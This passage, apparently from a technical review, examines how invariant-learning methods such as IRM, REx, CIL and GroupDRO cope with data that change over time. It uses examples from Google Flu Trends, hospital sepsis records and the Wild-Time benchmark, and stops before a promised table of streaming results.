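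Noise raises the penalty for both features, so it can make REx favor the spurious feature only when the invariant feature's loss is more variable. Suppose σ² is 0.36 for the invariant feature and 0.16 for the spurious one, and τ² is 0.0025, so the spurious feature's loss typically differs from its average by 0.05. With k records per environment, the average squared deviation is 0.36/k for the invariant feature and 0.0025 + 0.16/k for the spurious one. The invariant feature therefore gets the larger penalty when environments have fewer than 80 records. The Boston data for 2008–2010 average about 2,100 admissions a month and 70 a day. If exact dates were available, monthly environments would be large enough in this example, but daily ones would be too small.

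Lin and colleagues prove that, with enough environments, REx prefers the spurious feature with a probability of at least one in four. They put the threshold at a number of environments proportional to √n. That looks too low because, by the calculation above, this failure depends on the number of records per environment, which makes the threshold proportional to n.

Lin and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of Colored MNIST, originally in two environments, into 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 environments. The accuracy of IRMv1 and REx fell as the number of environments grew. With 1,024 environments of about 49 images each, IRMv1 reached 50.4% and REx 51.7%, both close to guessing. Seven other variants of IRM scored between 47.2% and 58.3%. Lin and colleagues' own method, continuous invariance learning (CIL), reached 67.2%.

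In this test, the link between colour and label changes only once, halfway through. A single cut there would recover the original two environments, on which Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM scored 66.9%. The experiment therefore measures the harm from needless cuts and provides little evidence about gradual drift.

A simulation with 2,000 records comes closer to gradual drift. One set of features agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the agreement of another set changes linearly. IRMv1's accuracy was 53.1% with 2 environments, 55.4% with 4, 30.7% with 16 and 25.9% with 100. ERM scored 25.3%, so IRMv1 had almost no advantage left with 100 environments. CIL scored 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. REx's best score is 46.5% in the main results but 55.8% in the appendix, with four environments, so CIL's lead over the older methods is only about 5 points.

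### Predicting the date instead of the label

IRM requires the label and date to be independent given the features. It tests this by checking whether the date changes the prediction of the label. Because independence is symmetric, CIL instead checks whether the label improves the prediction of the date.

CIL trains two additional models. One, h, predicts the date t from the features alone, and the other, g, predicts it from the features and the label. The penalty is the difference between their errors:

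λ · ( E[(t − h(Φ(x)))²] − E[(t − g(Φ(x), y))²] ).

Training alternates between improving g's date predictions and adjusting the rest of the model to lower the total loss. If the label doesn't help predict the date, the two errors are equal and the penalty is zero.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with two equally large periods. A spurious feature always equals the label in period 1 and is a coin toss in period 2. If the feature is +1 and the label is −1, the record must come from period 2. If both are +1, it comes from period 1 with probability two-thirds. The label therefore helps predict the period even when the feature is known, so the penalty is positive. If the feature instead matches the label 80% of the time in both periods, the two periods are equally likely whatever the label is.

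CIL trains the same two date models on all the records, so no single period needs many records. Its squared error also treats 2012 as closer to 2013 than to 2019, whereas separate environments ignore how far apart the years are. Reversing the order of the dates leaves the penalty unchanged, so CIL cannot learn the direction of a trend either.

CIL's check is weaker than IRM's ideal condition in one respect, because its penalty is zero whenever the label does not change the *average* date. Suppose a feature and a label each have two values, equally common every year, and the feature agrees with the label 70% of the time in year 1, 90% in year 2 and 70% in year 3. The average date is year 2 both among records where they agree and among records where they disagree. CIL's penalty is therefore zero, even though the feature is unstable and the ideal IRM problem would reject it. A relation that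 strengthens and then weakens, as a seasonal one might, can have this form.

On data from the payment company Alipay, the task was to predict whether a server's processor use would exceed 13%. The time index was the minute of the day, with 30 records for each of 1,440 minutes, and the older methods used one-hour windows. CIL's accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 66.5% for IRMv1, 65.9% for REx, 59.7% for GroupDRO and 57.4% for ERM. These differences far exceed the standard deviations, which were 1 point or less. But the test data came from 10:00 to 15:00 and the training data from the rest of the day, so the models interpolated between known hours and did not have to predict a later day.

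The Wild-Time portraits do provide a test on later years. In the worst test period, CIL's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 63.1% for ERM, 64.4% for IRM with overlapping windows and 69.6% for the best earlier method, which trains a single model on each year in turn. CIL's average was 82.9%, below the 84.3% that Yao and colleagues got by averaging a network's weights over the course of training. (Lin and colleagues label the averages "ID", for in-distribution, but the entries for the older methods are Wild-Time's averages on future years.) The 8-point gain over ERM in the worst period is encouraging, but it comes from only one dataset, on which ERM's average has a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs.

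### Environments without dates

Dates may also be the wrong way to divide the data. If a misleading pattern is equally common every year, no division by year will reveal it. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL that infers the environments:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model as a reference.
2. Keep it fixed and divide the records into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
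3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or GroupDRO.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour, so the second step tends to separate images by whether their colour agrees with the label. EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4% (2.7), compared with 65.5% (2.3) for IRM with the original environments. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, EIIL combined with GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%, while GroupDRO with the true groups reached 84.6%.

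How well EIIL works depends on the reference model's mistakes. When Creager and colleagues lowered the label noise in Colored MNIST to under 10%, ERM relied on shape and did well, while EIIL failed. If the reference model uses a good feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, EIIL can put the 10% of exceptions in their own environment. The feature's relationship to the label then seems to reverse between environments, so the IRM penalty favors discarding it. With hospital records, nobody would know beforehand whether the reference model relied on a good feature or a spurious one.

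The results are also somewhat optimistic. Where possible, Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier researchers had found with some access to suitable validation data. For toxic comment classification, they tuned all methods by worst-group accuracy, which requires the group labels.

Another option is to divide the data by a variable known to affect the relationship. *RiskTraf* (Wang and Liu, 2026) predicts traffic flow from road sensors that also record speed and occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor. The same flow can come with high or low occupancy, depending on congestion. The method scores each record by its standardized occupancy minus its standardized speed and divides the records into equal groups, from free-flowing to congested. It then uses REx across these groups to train a small correction to an existing forecasting model, and drops the correction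 if it does not reduce the validation error.

This makes sense for traffic because congestion recurs and engineers understand how it affects the sensor readings. A hospital could similarly divide its records by which troponin test it used, but not by a change nobody had noticed.

### Choosing the penalty without future data

Once the environments are fixed, someone still has to set λ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the 2020 paper behind DomainBed, argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. It compared three rules:

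- **Validation on the training environments.** Hold out some records from each one and choose the settings with the best pooled score. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leaving one environment out.** Hold out each environment in turn, average the scores, and retrain on everything with the best settings. This assumes that training and test environments are draws from the same population of environments, which leaves no room for a trend.
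- **Validation on the test environment.** Choose the settings that do best on data like the test data. The paper allowed each method 20 tries and did not consider the result a valid benchmark.

In a comparison of 45,900 trained networks, carefully tuned ERM did as well as the best specialized methods on images. This changed how people interpreted earlier successes, some of which may have depended on looking at the test data.

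The first rule, choosing the penalty by performance on held-out records from the training environments, is the usual one, and it favours weak penalties. In the two-bit example from Kamath and colleagues, ERM has a lower loss than the ideal invariant predictor in both training environments, so this rule favours ERM even though it does much worse in the test environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise attributes the poor results of many methods on DomainBed to validation data that contain the spurious correlation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps the rule because it prevents leaks from the test data, but says it may not be the best guide.

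Yao and colleagues used this rule on Wild-Time. They held out a random 10% of the records from each training timestamp, or 20% for the hospital tasks, and then retrained on all the training data with the chosen settings. The IRM penalty weight was 1 on every task, and CORAL's was between 0.1 and 1. Guo and colleagues also ended up with small penalties on the Boston records. Weak results for these objectives on dated data may therefore partly reflect penalties too small to have much effect. Larger penalties might have done even worse, though, and we can't tell from past data alone.

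*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) proves that if two versions of a model disagree on at least one input, no rule that sees only past data can always choose the more accurate one. Future data might consist only of that input, and then either version could be right, depending on the label. A rule can still do well if future data is restricted in some way, but its success then depends on that restriction.

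Their own rule has a more modest aim. They save 51 checkpoints (copies of the network) during training, keep those whose validation accuracy is within half a point of the best, and choose the one with the most reliable probabilities on the validation data. They tested the rule on 360 training runs with ERM, IRM, CORAL, GroupDRO and V-REx, using two image collections. Compared with choosing the most accurate checkpoint, it slightly improved the probabilities on the unseen environment, lowering the average log loss by 0.030 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.048). Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the interval ran from −0.06 to +0.50, so there may have been no gain.

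The accuracy filter is essential because, on one collection, choosing by calibration alone (how well probabilities match observed frequencies) selected the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with an accuracy of around 2%. Liu and colleagues did not use time periods as environments, and they used their rule to choose among checkpoints from a single run, not to choose λ.

### Random past data or the latest period

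Another rule, possible with dated data, is to train on earlier periods and validate on the latest one, which at least tests a model on a change it has not seen. In a simulation in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model trained on pooled data and a transfer-learning method both did well when the training and validation data came from before a shift, but their scores dropped sharply on data from after it. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of dated tables from industry, likewise found that models rank differently on a random test set than on one from a later period.

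Validating on the latest period works only if that period differs enough from the training periods. Suppose the two-bit example has a third period for validation. ERM trained on the first two periods beats the invariant predictor on the third unless the varying bit is wrong more than about 34% of the time. If the bit's error rate has risen from 25% to 30%, ERM's loss is 0.17 and the invariant predictor's is 0.18, so the forecaster would choose ERM and have no protection against a later reversal.

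Validating on the latest data also takes the newest data out of training. Cai and Ye measured the effect on TabReD with eleven kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees. Validating on random past data instead improved performance by 2.17% on average. In experiments with three of the models, they separated two causes: moving the training data closer to the test period improved performance by 1.62%, and making the time gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test improved it by 0.59%.

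However, random validation raised the standard deviation of the results by 154% on average. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the newest data and validating on the oldest, with about the same time gap between them as between the training and test data. This gained 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

Validating backwards assumes that a step into the past is about as hard as a step into the future. Cai and Ye support this with maps of the distance between data from different dates, but their distance measure compares only averages, so it can't show whether the label's dependence on the inputs changes symmetrically. For example, a hospital that has switched to a more sensitive troponin test would validate its model on results from the old test. Cai and Ye's experiments also used ordinary training, where validation mainly decides when to stop, so the results don't show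 which rule chooses the best λ for IRM or CORAL.

Holding out the latest period to choose λ keeps the newest records out of training, but retraining on all periods with the chosen λ is a simple way to avoid most of that loss. The best λ may shift a little when the extra period is added.

A single period may also have too few records to separate similar models. Including older periods reduces the noise but makes the validation data less relevant. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose how far back to go with a window whose length adapts to how fast the distribution has been changing. They compare two models at a time by estimating the difference between their errors, and run a knockout tournament when there are more than two. They prove that the winner is close to the best candidate for the current period. Whether that holds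 for the next period depends on how much the distribution changes in between.

Yao and colleagues chose the date that separates past from future in Wild-Time by trying splits that put 40% to 80% of the data in the past and keeping the one where ERM's performance dropped most. This makes Wild-Time a hard test, because the future data differ from the past more than they would at a typical date. Settings chosen on random past records are unlikely to reflect that larger difference.

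## Why a relationship that held in the past can stop holding

A careful choice of environments and penalty can help a forecaster find relationships that stayed the same in the past, but it cannot show that they will hold next year.

### Invariant under which changes?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it names the changes under which the relation stays the same. Lopez-Paz, who helped introduce IRM, quotes this passage in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) and adds that training covers only some of the environments in which a model has to work. Woodward also writes, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, that invariance comes in degrees, so some relations may hold under more kinds of change than others.

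With dated records, the relevant changes are the ones that happened between the first and last training periods. A relation that held from 2008 to 2016 survived whatever happened in those years, such as staff turnover and several flu seasons. The records contain no test of a change that had not yet happened. An expired invariance is a relation that was the same in every training period and no longer holds in a later one:

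P_t(y | Φ(x)) is the same for t = 1, …, T, but P_{T+1}(y | Φ(x)) is different.

IRM's constraint covers only the periods up to T. Applying it to T + 1 requires a further assumption. Lazzaretto and colleagues make this assumption explicit for their own method, where the split they find between stable and changing parts must also hold at times not yet seen. A longer history makes this more plausible only if it contains more kinds of change, so three turbulent years may be a better test of a relationship than ten quiet ones.

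Requiring stability over time can also remove new relations that will last. Lopez-Paz argues that environments for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data, should not be slices of time, because new patterns would then count as non-invariant. For example, IRM would penalize a model for using troponin results if their meaning changed when the newer tests arrived, even if the new meaning lasted for decades. Lopez-Paz suggests using unrelated groups of users instead, which avoids this problem, but agreement between groups today is weak evidence that a relation will last.

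### Two futures with the same past

Suppose a label is yes half the time and no half the time, and two features predict it. Feature A matches the label 80% of the time in each of six years. Feature B matches it 95% of the time in year 1, falling by 3 percentage points a year to 80% in year 6. Their errors are independent.

Across all six years, B matches the label 87.5% of the time, so ERM follows B whenever the features disagree. CORAL follows B too, for the same reason that it keeps colour on Colored MNIST. The solution to the ideal IRM problem uses only A. GroupDRO with cross-entropy loss fits year 6, the hardest year. The features are equally accurate in that year, so the model gives both labels equal probability when they disagree.

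In year 7, B falls to 77%. The table shows each method's accuracy if A stays at 80% and if A drops to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

| Method | When the features disagree | Accuracy if A holds | Accuracy if A drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal IRM | Follows A | 80% | 50% |
| ERM and CORAL | Follows B | 77% | 77% |
| GroupDRO | Tosses a coin | 78.5% | 63.5% |

The training data are identical in the two futures, so any method that uses only those data produces the same model in both, and no model is best in both. Using the order of the years does not help, because a method that extrapolates B's decline would correctly predict 77% for B, switch to A, and lose 27 points if A breaks.

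Relying on A gains 3 points if A holds and loses 27 if it breaks, so A is the better bet only if the chance of a break is below 10%. That threshold changes if B might also collapse, because relying on A gains 30 points if B drops to 50% while A holds. The choice depends on how likely each outcome is, and six years of records are not enough to determine that.

Outside knowledge could indicate that a relationship is about to stop holding. If A is a laboratory result and the hospital has ordered a new machine to measure it, A's relationship with the outcome may soon change. Another hospital may already have made the same switch and know what happened.

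Data from year 7 would also help, even without labels. A and B would agree on 66% of records if A holds and on 50% if it breaks. But agreement would also be 50% if A held and B collapsed, so unlabelled data can show that a feature has broken but not which one. Fifty labelled records can help identify it, because A would match about 40 of the labels if it holds and about 25 if it breaks.

### A spurious relation that never varied

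Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Engineers compared 50 million common queries with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the few dozen that matched those figures best. Many things besides flu peak in winter, including searches about high-school basketball. The engineers removed those searches, but other queries could still have been tracking the season.

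Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) note in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that only seasonal flu occurred in the five years of data behind the original model. The engineers had held out one season for testing, and the model did about as well on it as on the others. This was a version of leaving one environment out. But the held-out season was another ordinary flu season, so the test could not show how the model would perform when flu no longer coincided with winter.

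Cook and colleagues found that the correlation between Google Flu Trends' estimates and the CDC figures fell from 0.91 before the 2009 H1N1 pandemic to 0.29 between late March and early August 2009, after the new virus arrived. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the original model registered only 3% of that wave's extra illness. They also report an R² (the share of variation that a linear fit explains) of 0.91 for the early wave, so the estimates may have risen and fallen with the illness but been far too low. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

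IRM could not have detected a link to winter with these data, because every training season had the same link.

### A changed mechanism

The pandemic also changed the relationship between illness and searches. Before it, searches for the symptoms of flu, bronchitis and pneumonia all tracked the CDC figures closely. During the pandemic, searches for flu symptoms still did, but searches for bronchitis and pneumonia symptoms fell well short of those figures, especially in the second wave from August to December. This mattered because searches for complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the original model's search volume.

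Flu can cause pneumonia, which can lead someone to search for it. These queries could therefore have had a real causal link to flu that weakened when the virus or people's behaviour changed. Cook and colleagues could not determine the exact cause, but they mention the new virus's complications, differences between summer and winter searches, and changes in how readily people with mild symptoms saw a doctor. The weaker link between fever and bacterial sepsis in 2020 was a similar change in mechanism.

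Google retrained the model in September 2009 with data from the first months of the pandemic. Searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the new model's search volume, up from 8% in the original. In the second wave, most of which came after the new training data ended, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.985 with the CDC figures. The original model's correlation was also high, at 0.916, but its typical error was more than three times as large. Five ordinary flu seasons had not revealed this weakness, which became apparent within a few months of a different kind of epidemic.

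### Changed measurement and coding

A relationship can stop holding because a hospital changes how it keeps records, even if its patients stay the same. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied sepsis prediction at Beth Israel, which switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015. They trained models on patients from 2008–2010, using the kinds of information that Epic's alarm uses. They then removed nine conditions identified through diagnosis codes, such as diabetes and hypertension, from the inputs and retrained the models. The table gives AUROC on patients from each period. The recurrent network is a neural network that processes a patient's measurements hour by hour.

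| Model | Codes | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Included | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Recurrent network | Removed | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | Included | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression | Removed | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The network ended up barely better than guessing with the codes, but lost only 0.045 without them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the coding switch was a major cause of the decline. This is convincing for the network, but logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so its decline must have come mostly from something else.

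The network's score hardly changed between 2008–2010 and 2011–2013, when the hospital still used ICD-9, so comparing those periods would have given little reason to distrust the codes. Mixing patients from all years before splitting them into training and test sets also hid the problem. The network then scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. But hospitals knew the date of the switch from ICD-9 in advance, so they could have anticipated the problem without any data.

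An obvious remedy is to translate the old codes into new ones. *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure* (2025) did this with published maps for the same database, which contains both versions. But the translation can be very imprecise. Wang (2026) found in *Laya-IsoToken* that the official American mappings link a single ICD-9 code to as many as 453 ICD-10 codes.

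Wang tested systems that learn to assign ICD-9 codes to discharge summaries and then have to assign ICD-10 codes without new training examples. Wang measured F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. Using the official mappings gave an F1 of 20%, or 29% after removing competing codes for the same phrase. Wang's own method, which uses the published descriptions of the new codes, reached 32%, and 51% on broad diagnosis categories. Translating codes should therefore do less harm to a model that only uses whether a patient has diabetes.

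Yao and colleagues describe the inputs to their hospital tasks as ICD-9 codes, but most of their test period, 2014–2019, came after the switch to ICD-10. Scores on these tasks may therefore depend partly on how ICD-10 codes were handled.

### Changed labels

The label for similar topics can change too. For their preprint task, Yao and colleagues report that "neural network attack" was originally a popular keyword in computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning. One of their training titles, about deep learning in adversarial settings, is labeled as security, while a later test title about a "blackbox attack" is labeled as machine learning.

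The association may have changed because researchers now file the same kind of paper under a different category, which would change what the label means in practice, or because machine-learning researchers have taken up a topic that security researchers used to dominate. A classifier that learned the old association would make the same mistakes in either case. The change was gradual, so IRM might have learned to rely less on the phrase if the shift was already visible by 2016, the last training year.

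The Boston sepsis data show a clearer change in how a label was assigned. Yang and colleagues used a standard definition that dates the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors order antibiotics and take samples to test for infection. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. Antibiotic use changed little. The same infection could get a later onset time, or no sepsis label, because doctors tested differently. Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that hospital acquisitions and partnerships might have changed the mix of patients and, with it, testing practices, so the illness itself may also have changed.

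### People who respond to the model

Some relationships break because a model starts to use them. In strategic classification, people change their own data to get a better decision. Performative prediction is the broader case in which a model's predictions change the data it later encounters. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data after the release of a model with parameters θ. The loss that matters is then

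E_{(x, y) ~ D(θ)} [loss of model θ on (x, y)],

but the training data come from a time when people were responding to a different model or to none.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants would repay a loan. Of those who would, 80% have a letter of reference, compared with 20% of the others. An applicant with a letter therefore has an 80% chance of repaying. Once applicants learn that the lender's model rewards letters, half of those without a letter get one. Now 90% of the applicants who would repay have a letter, as do 60% of the others, so the chance that an applicant with a letter would repay falls to 60%.

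The old relationship can break down no matter how many years it had lasted. An objective that discards less stable features could make the problem worse, because applicants would have more reason to fake the feature that remains. The relationship can survive if applicants respond by changing something real, such as paying off other debts.

A relationship can also weaken when people act on a model's predictions in good faith. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat high-risk patients earlier, fewer of them may develop sepsis, which would weaken the old link between their symptoms and the outcome.

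Google Flu Trends is a small example. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that searches for one of the model's queries increased immediately after the *New York Times* named that query in a story about the launch. The readers were probably just curious, unlike malware authors, who rewrite their programs to evade detectors. Google kept the list of queries confidential because it expected publication to distort the estimates.

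### The dispute over Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of Google Flu Trends came later, when it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits in the week of 13 January 2013 were for flu-like illness. The CDC figure was 4.52%. The CDC figures had peaked three weeks earlier, so Olson and colleagues, who compare each series at its own peak, report a smaller gap of 10.6% to 6.1%. They also found that the updated model's national R² fell from 0.94 in the years used for fitting to 0.73 in later use, while the original model's fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

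Copeland and colleagues, who worked on the system at Google, blame media coverage. They believe alarming news about flu led worried people to search for it. Their system could filter out sudden spikes, which usually last three to seven days, but not a surge that lasted all season.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates were already too high the previous winter. Copeland and colleagues report that the largest error before the 2012–2013 season was only about 1.1 percentage points, but the true figure that week was 1.74%, so the estimate of 2.86% was 64% too high. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes the errors at least partly to changes Google made to its search engine. In 2011 and 2012, Google began to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase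 in flu.

Olson and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including differences in the timing, location and age pattern of epidemics between the fitting period and later use. News coverage, a redesigned search page and a different epidemic can all change the number of searches in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate using weekly totals alone. The remedy depends on the cause, since a filter for news coverage would not correct for a change to the search page.

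Some of the error came from the model, which was rather crude and which Google had not updated since 2009. When Copeland and colleagues retrained it on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. A different regression method, which gave each query its own weight, lowered the estimate to 5.82%, removing more than three-quarters of the error. They developed this method after seeing the failure, so it might not have done as well if they had chosen it beforehand.

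Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each estimate with the previous three weeks of CDC figures and Google estimates, which does not require knowing the cause. The correction reduced the error by 80% in 2012–2013 and by 44% over five seasons. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

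### Are causal relations safe?

Even a causal relation can stop holding. In a passage that Lopez-Paz quotes, Woodward counts a relation as causal if it is invariant under *some* appropriate set of interventions, so it may still fail under others. Using the true causes of the label instead of proxies, as a defender of IRM might suggest, would therefore not guarantee that a model avoids failures like these.

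*Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a blog post on Woodward's ideas, gives examples of causal relationships that depend on background conditions to different degrees. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would cause death under almost any conditions. Dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building causes it to land in a particular spot, but a slightly different wind would have taken it elsewhere.

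Joshua Knobe gives a social example in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*. In a racist society, genes for dark skin can cause illiteracy because schools turn dark-skinned children away. Changing the genes would change the outcome, so the relation is causal, but it would disappear if the racism ended. A model trained in that society could find the same relation every year.

In the virus example used to introduce IRM, exposure causes severity and severity causes temperature. The example shows which changes matter. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting severity from exposure alone or from temperature alone. Each predictor keeps the weight that was best in the environment with a variance of 10 while something else changes.

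| Change | Error using exposure | Error using temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.95 |
| The variance of exposure doubles | 10 | 0.98 |
| A drug makes temperature unrelated to severity | 10 | 20.9 |
| A treatment halves the effect of exposure | 12.5 | 0.94 |
| The hospital doubles the scale on which it records exposure | 20 | 0.95 |

The causal predictor still works when the amount of variation in exposure changes, or when a drug affects only temperature. These are the changes IRM's theory protects against. If a treatment changes the effect of exposure, or exposure is recorded in a new way, the causal predictor does no better than always predicting the average severity, while temperature works as well as before. A change in how the hospital defines severity could make both predictors fail.

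The causal relation can still hold when people respond by changing the cause itself. If they change only its recorded value, the relation between that value and the outcome breaks.

In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) include an explicit region of applicability in their definition of a causal mechanism. For a hospital, that region might be all admissions before a change in treatment. They also cite Judea Pearl's view that causal knowledge consists of extra assumptions about what stays invariant under a specified modification. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to think that next year will still fall within the region, and a causal diagram alone does not provide one.

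Knowing how a hospital produces its records can be more useful than knowing which variables are causes. Yang and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on only age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Its AUROC fell from 0.723 in 2008–2010 to 0.707 in 2017–2019, a much smaller drop than for the network that used diagnosis codes. Vital signs are largely effects of an infection, so they would not count as safe under IRM's causal theory. But a hospital could reasonably have expected them to stay predictive, because it changes how it measures a pulse much less often than how it codes a diagnosis.

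## Results on general benchmarks of change over time

A worked example can show that IRM, CORAL or GroupDRO may fail, but not how well they usually perform on real timestamped data. Benchmarks give a better indication because they train every method on the same past records and test it on the same later ones.

### Wild-Time

Wild-Time was the first broad benchmark of this kind. Yao and colleagues built six tasks from five datasets. The table gives ERM's scores on held-out records from the training years and on records from the test years. Scores are AUROC × 100 for predicting deaths and percent accuracy for the other tasks.

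| Task | Training years | Test years | ERM, past | ERM, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 1930–1969 | 1970 onwards | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images (62 types) | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline (11 types) | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
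| Preprint subject from its title (172 types) | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

ERM's scores fell on every task, by 4 to 18.5 points. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but these scores fell by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values.

The drops don't show how often ordinary models go out of date, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance declined substantially and gradually. They left out a rainfall dataset on which ERM's performance barely fell, and a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to their targets, because performance on it fell suddenly in 2017. Wild-Time therefore provides little evidence about sudden breaks. Performance doesn't decline steadily on some of the included tasks either. On the portraits, models did better on 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986, although the later years are further from the training data.

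The main evaluation uses one fixed split and averages a model's score over the test periods, weighting each period equally regardless of how many records it has. Yao and colleagues also report the score in the worst test period. A second, streaming evaluation trains the model on each timestamp in turn and tests it on the next few, such as the next three years for headlines. This is closer to how organizations use models they update often.

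### Are the later records just harder?

ERM's score could fall because later records are harder to classify, even for a model trained on similar ones. As a check, Yao and colleagues trained ERM on data from all years mixed together and tested it on the same later records. Its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 78.1% on headlines, from 45.9% to 52.1% on preprints and from 54.1% to 57.8% on satellite images. The score for deaths rose from 72.9 to 91.0. On the portraits, the mixed model reached 94.6%. (The comparison table puts ordinary ERM at 82.0% there, which is the score of a different method in the main results, but the gain over ERM's actual 79.5% is even larger.)

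On these five tasks, most of the drop seems to come from the change over time. Readmission is the exception, because mixing the years lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%. Later readmissions may be harder to predict, or the difference may be noise, since ERM's accuracy on this task had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs.

The mixed training set in this check may overlap with the test set, because the paper describes the first as the training data from all years and the second as all the later records. If so, the mixed model could have memorized some answers. But memorization probably didn't help it much, since it scored about the same on the later records as ordinary ERM did on held-out past ones, or slightly worse.

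### The three objectives on Wild-Time

The next table compares ERM with IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO on the later records. The latter three use overlapping time windows as environments. Brackets give the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Task | ERM | IRM | CORAL | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 79.5 (6.2) | 80.5 (3.5) | 77.5 (2.2) | 77.1 (1.7) |
| Satellite images | 54.1 (0.3) | 45.0 (1.2) | 49.4 (0.4) | 43.9 (0.6) |
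| Readmission | 61.3 (3.5) | 56.5 (3.4) | 57.3 (4.5) | 56.1 (4.4) |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 (9.0) | 76.2 (6.3) | 78.0 (2.6) | 76.9 (4.7) |
| Headlines | 70.4 (1.2) | 70.2 (1.1) | 70.1 (0.6) | 69.5 (0.5) |
| Preprint subjects | 45.9 (1.0) | 35.8 (0.9) | 42.3 (0.6) | 39.1 (0.5) |

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO beat ERM in 4 of 18 comparisons. Three of the four gains are in predicting deaths in hospital, where ERM's score varied enormously between runs. None of the four is as large as one standard error of the difference, the typical size of the error due to chance. The six losses on satellite images and preprints are all more than five standard errors. The other eight comparisons are also losses, but three runs are too few to tell whether these losses or the four gains are real.

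The best result for predicting deaths, CORAL's average of 78.0, also looks odd. This task has only two test periods, and CORAL scored 64.8 in the worse one, so it must have scored about 91 in the other. That is higher than the 88.8 it scored on past data, which is possible, but the result is a weak basis for recommending CORAL to a hospital.

GroupDRO trains for the worst past period, but in the worst future period it beat ERM only for deaths. On the preprints, its worst-period score was 37.2%, compared with 44.1% for ERM. This doesn't contradict GroupDRO's guarantee, which covers only mixtures of past periods.

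The pattern of results differed between the two tasks with clear losses. On the satellite images, IRM was already far less accurate than ERM on past images, at 46.6% against 58.1%. It remained less accurate on future images, even though its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points while ERM's fell by 4.0.

On the preprints, CORAL was almost as accurate as ERM on past titles (53.3% against 53.8%) but 3.6 points worse on later ones. This may be because the mix of subjects changed over the years, which can make CORAL penalize even good features.

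Fine-tuning, which trains on one year after another and so finishes with the newest titles, did better on this task, reaching 50.3%. But its score for predicting deaths was 63.4, well below ERM's. Yao and colleagues write that such incremental methods do worse than invariant learning on every task except the portraits, and take this as a sign of the power of invariance. Their table contradicts this for preprints and readmission, where all four incremental methods beat IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO.

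They report that the streaming evaluation mostly led to the same conclusions as the fixed split. Overall, they conclude that no method they tried was consistently more robust than ERM.

### Comparing with the latest model

Madaan and colleagues ran a second streaming test in 2025 on four of the Wild-Time datasets, with a stronger baseline. At each timestamp, they trained ERM on all the data so far. They also fine-tuned a "recent" model on each new period, starting from its parameters after the previous period. They scored each method on the next ten years for portraits, three for headlines, and six for preprints and satellite images. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

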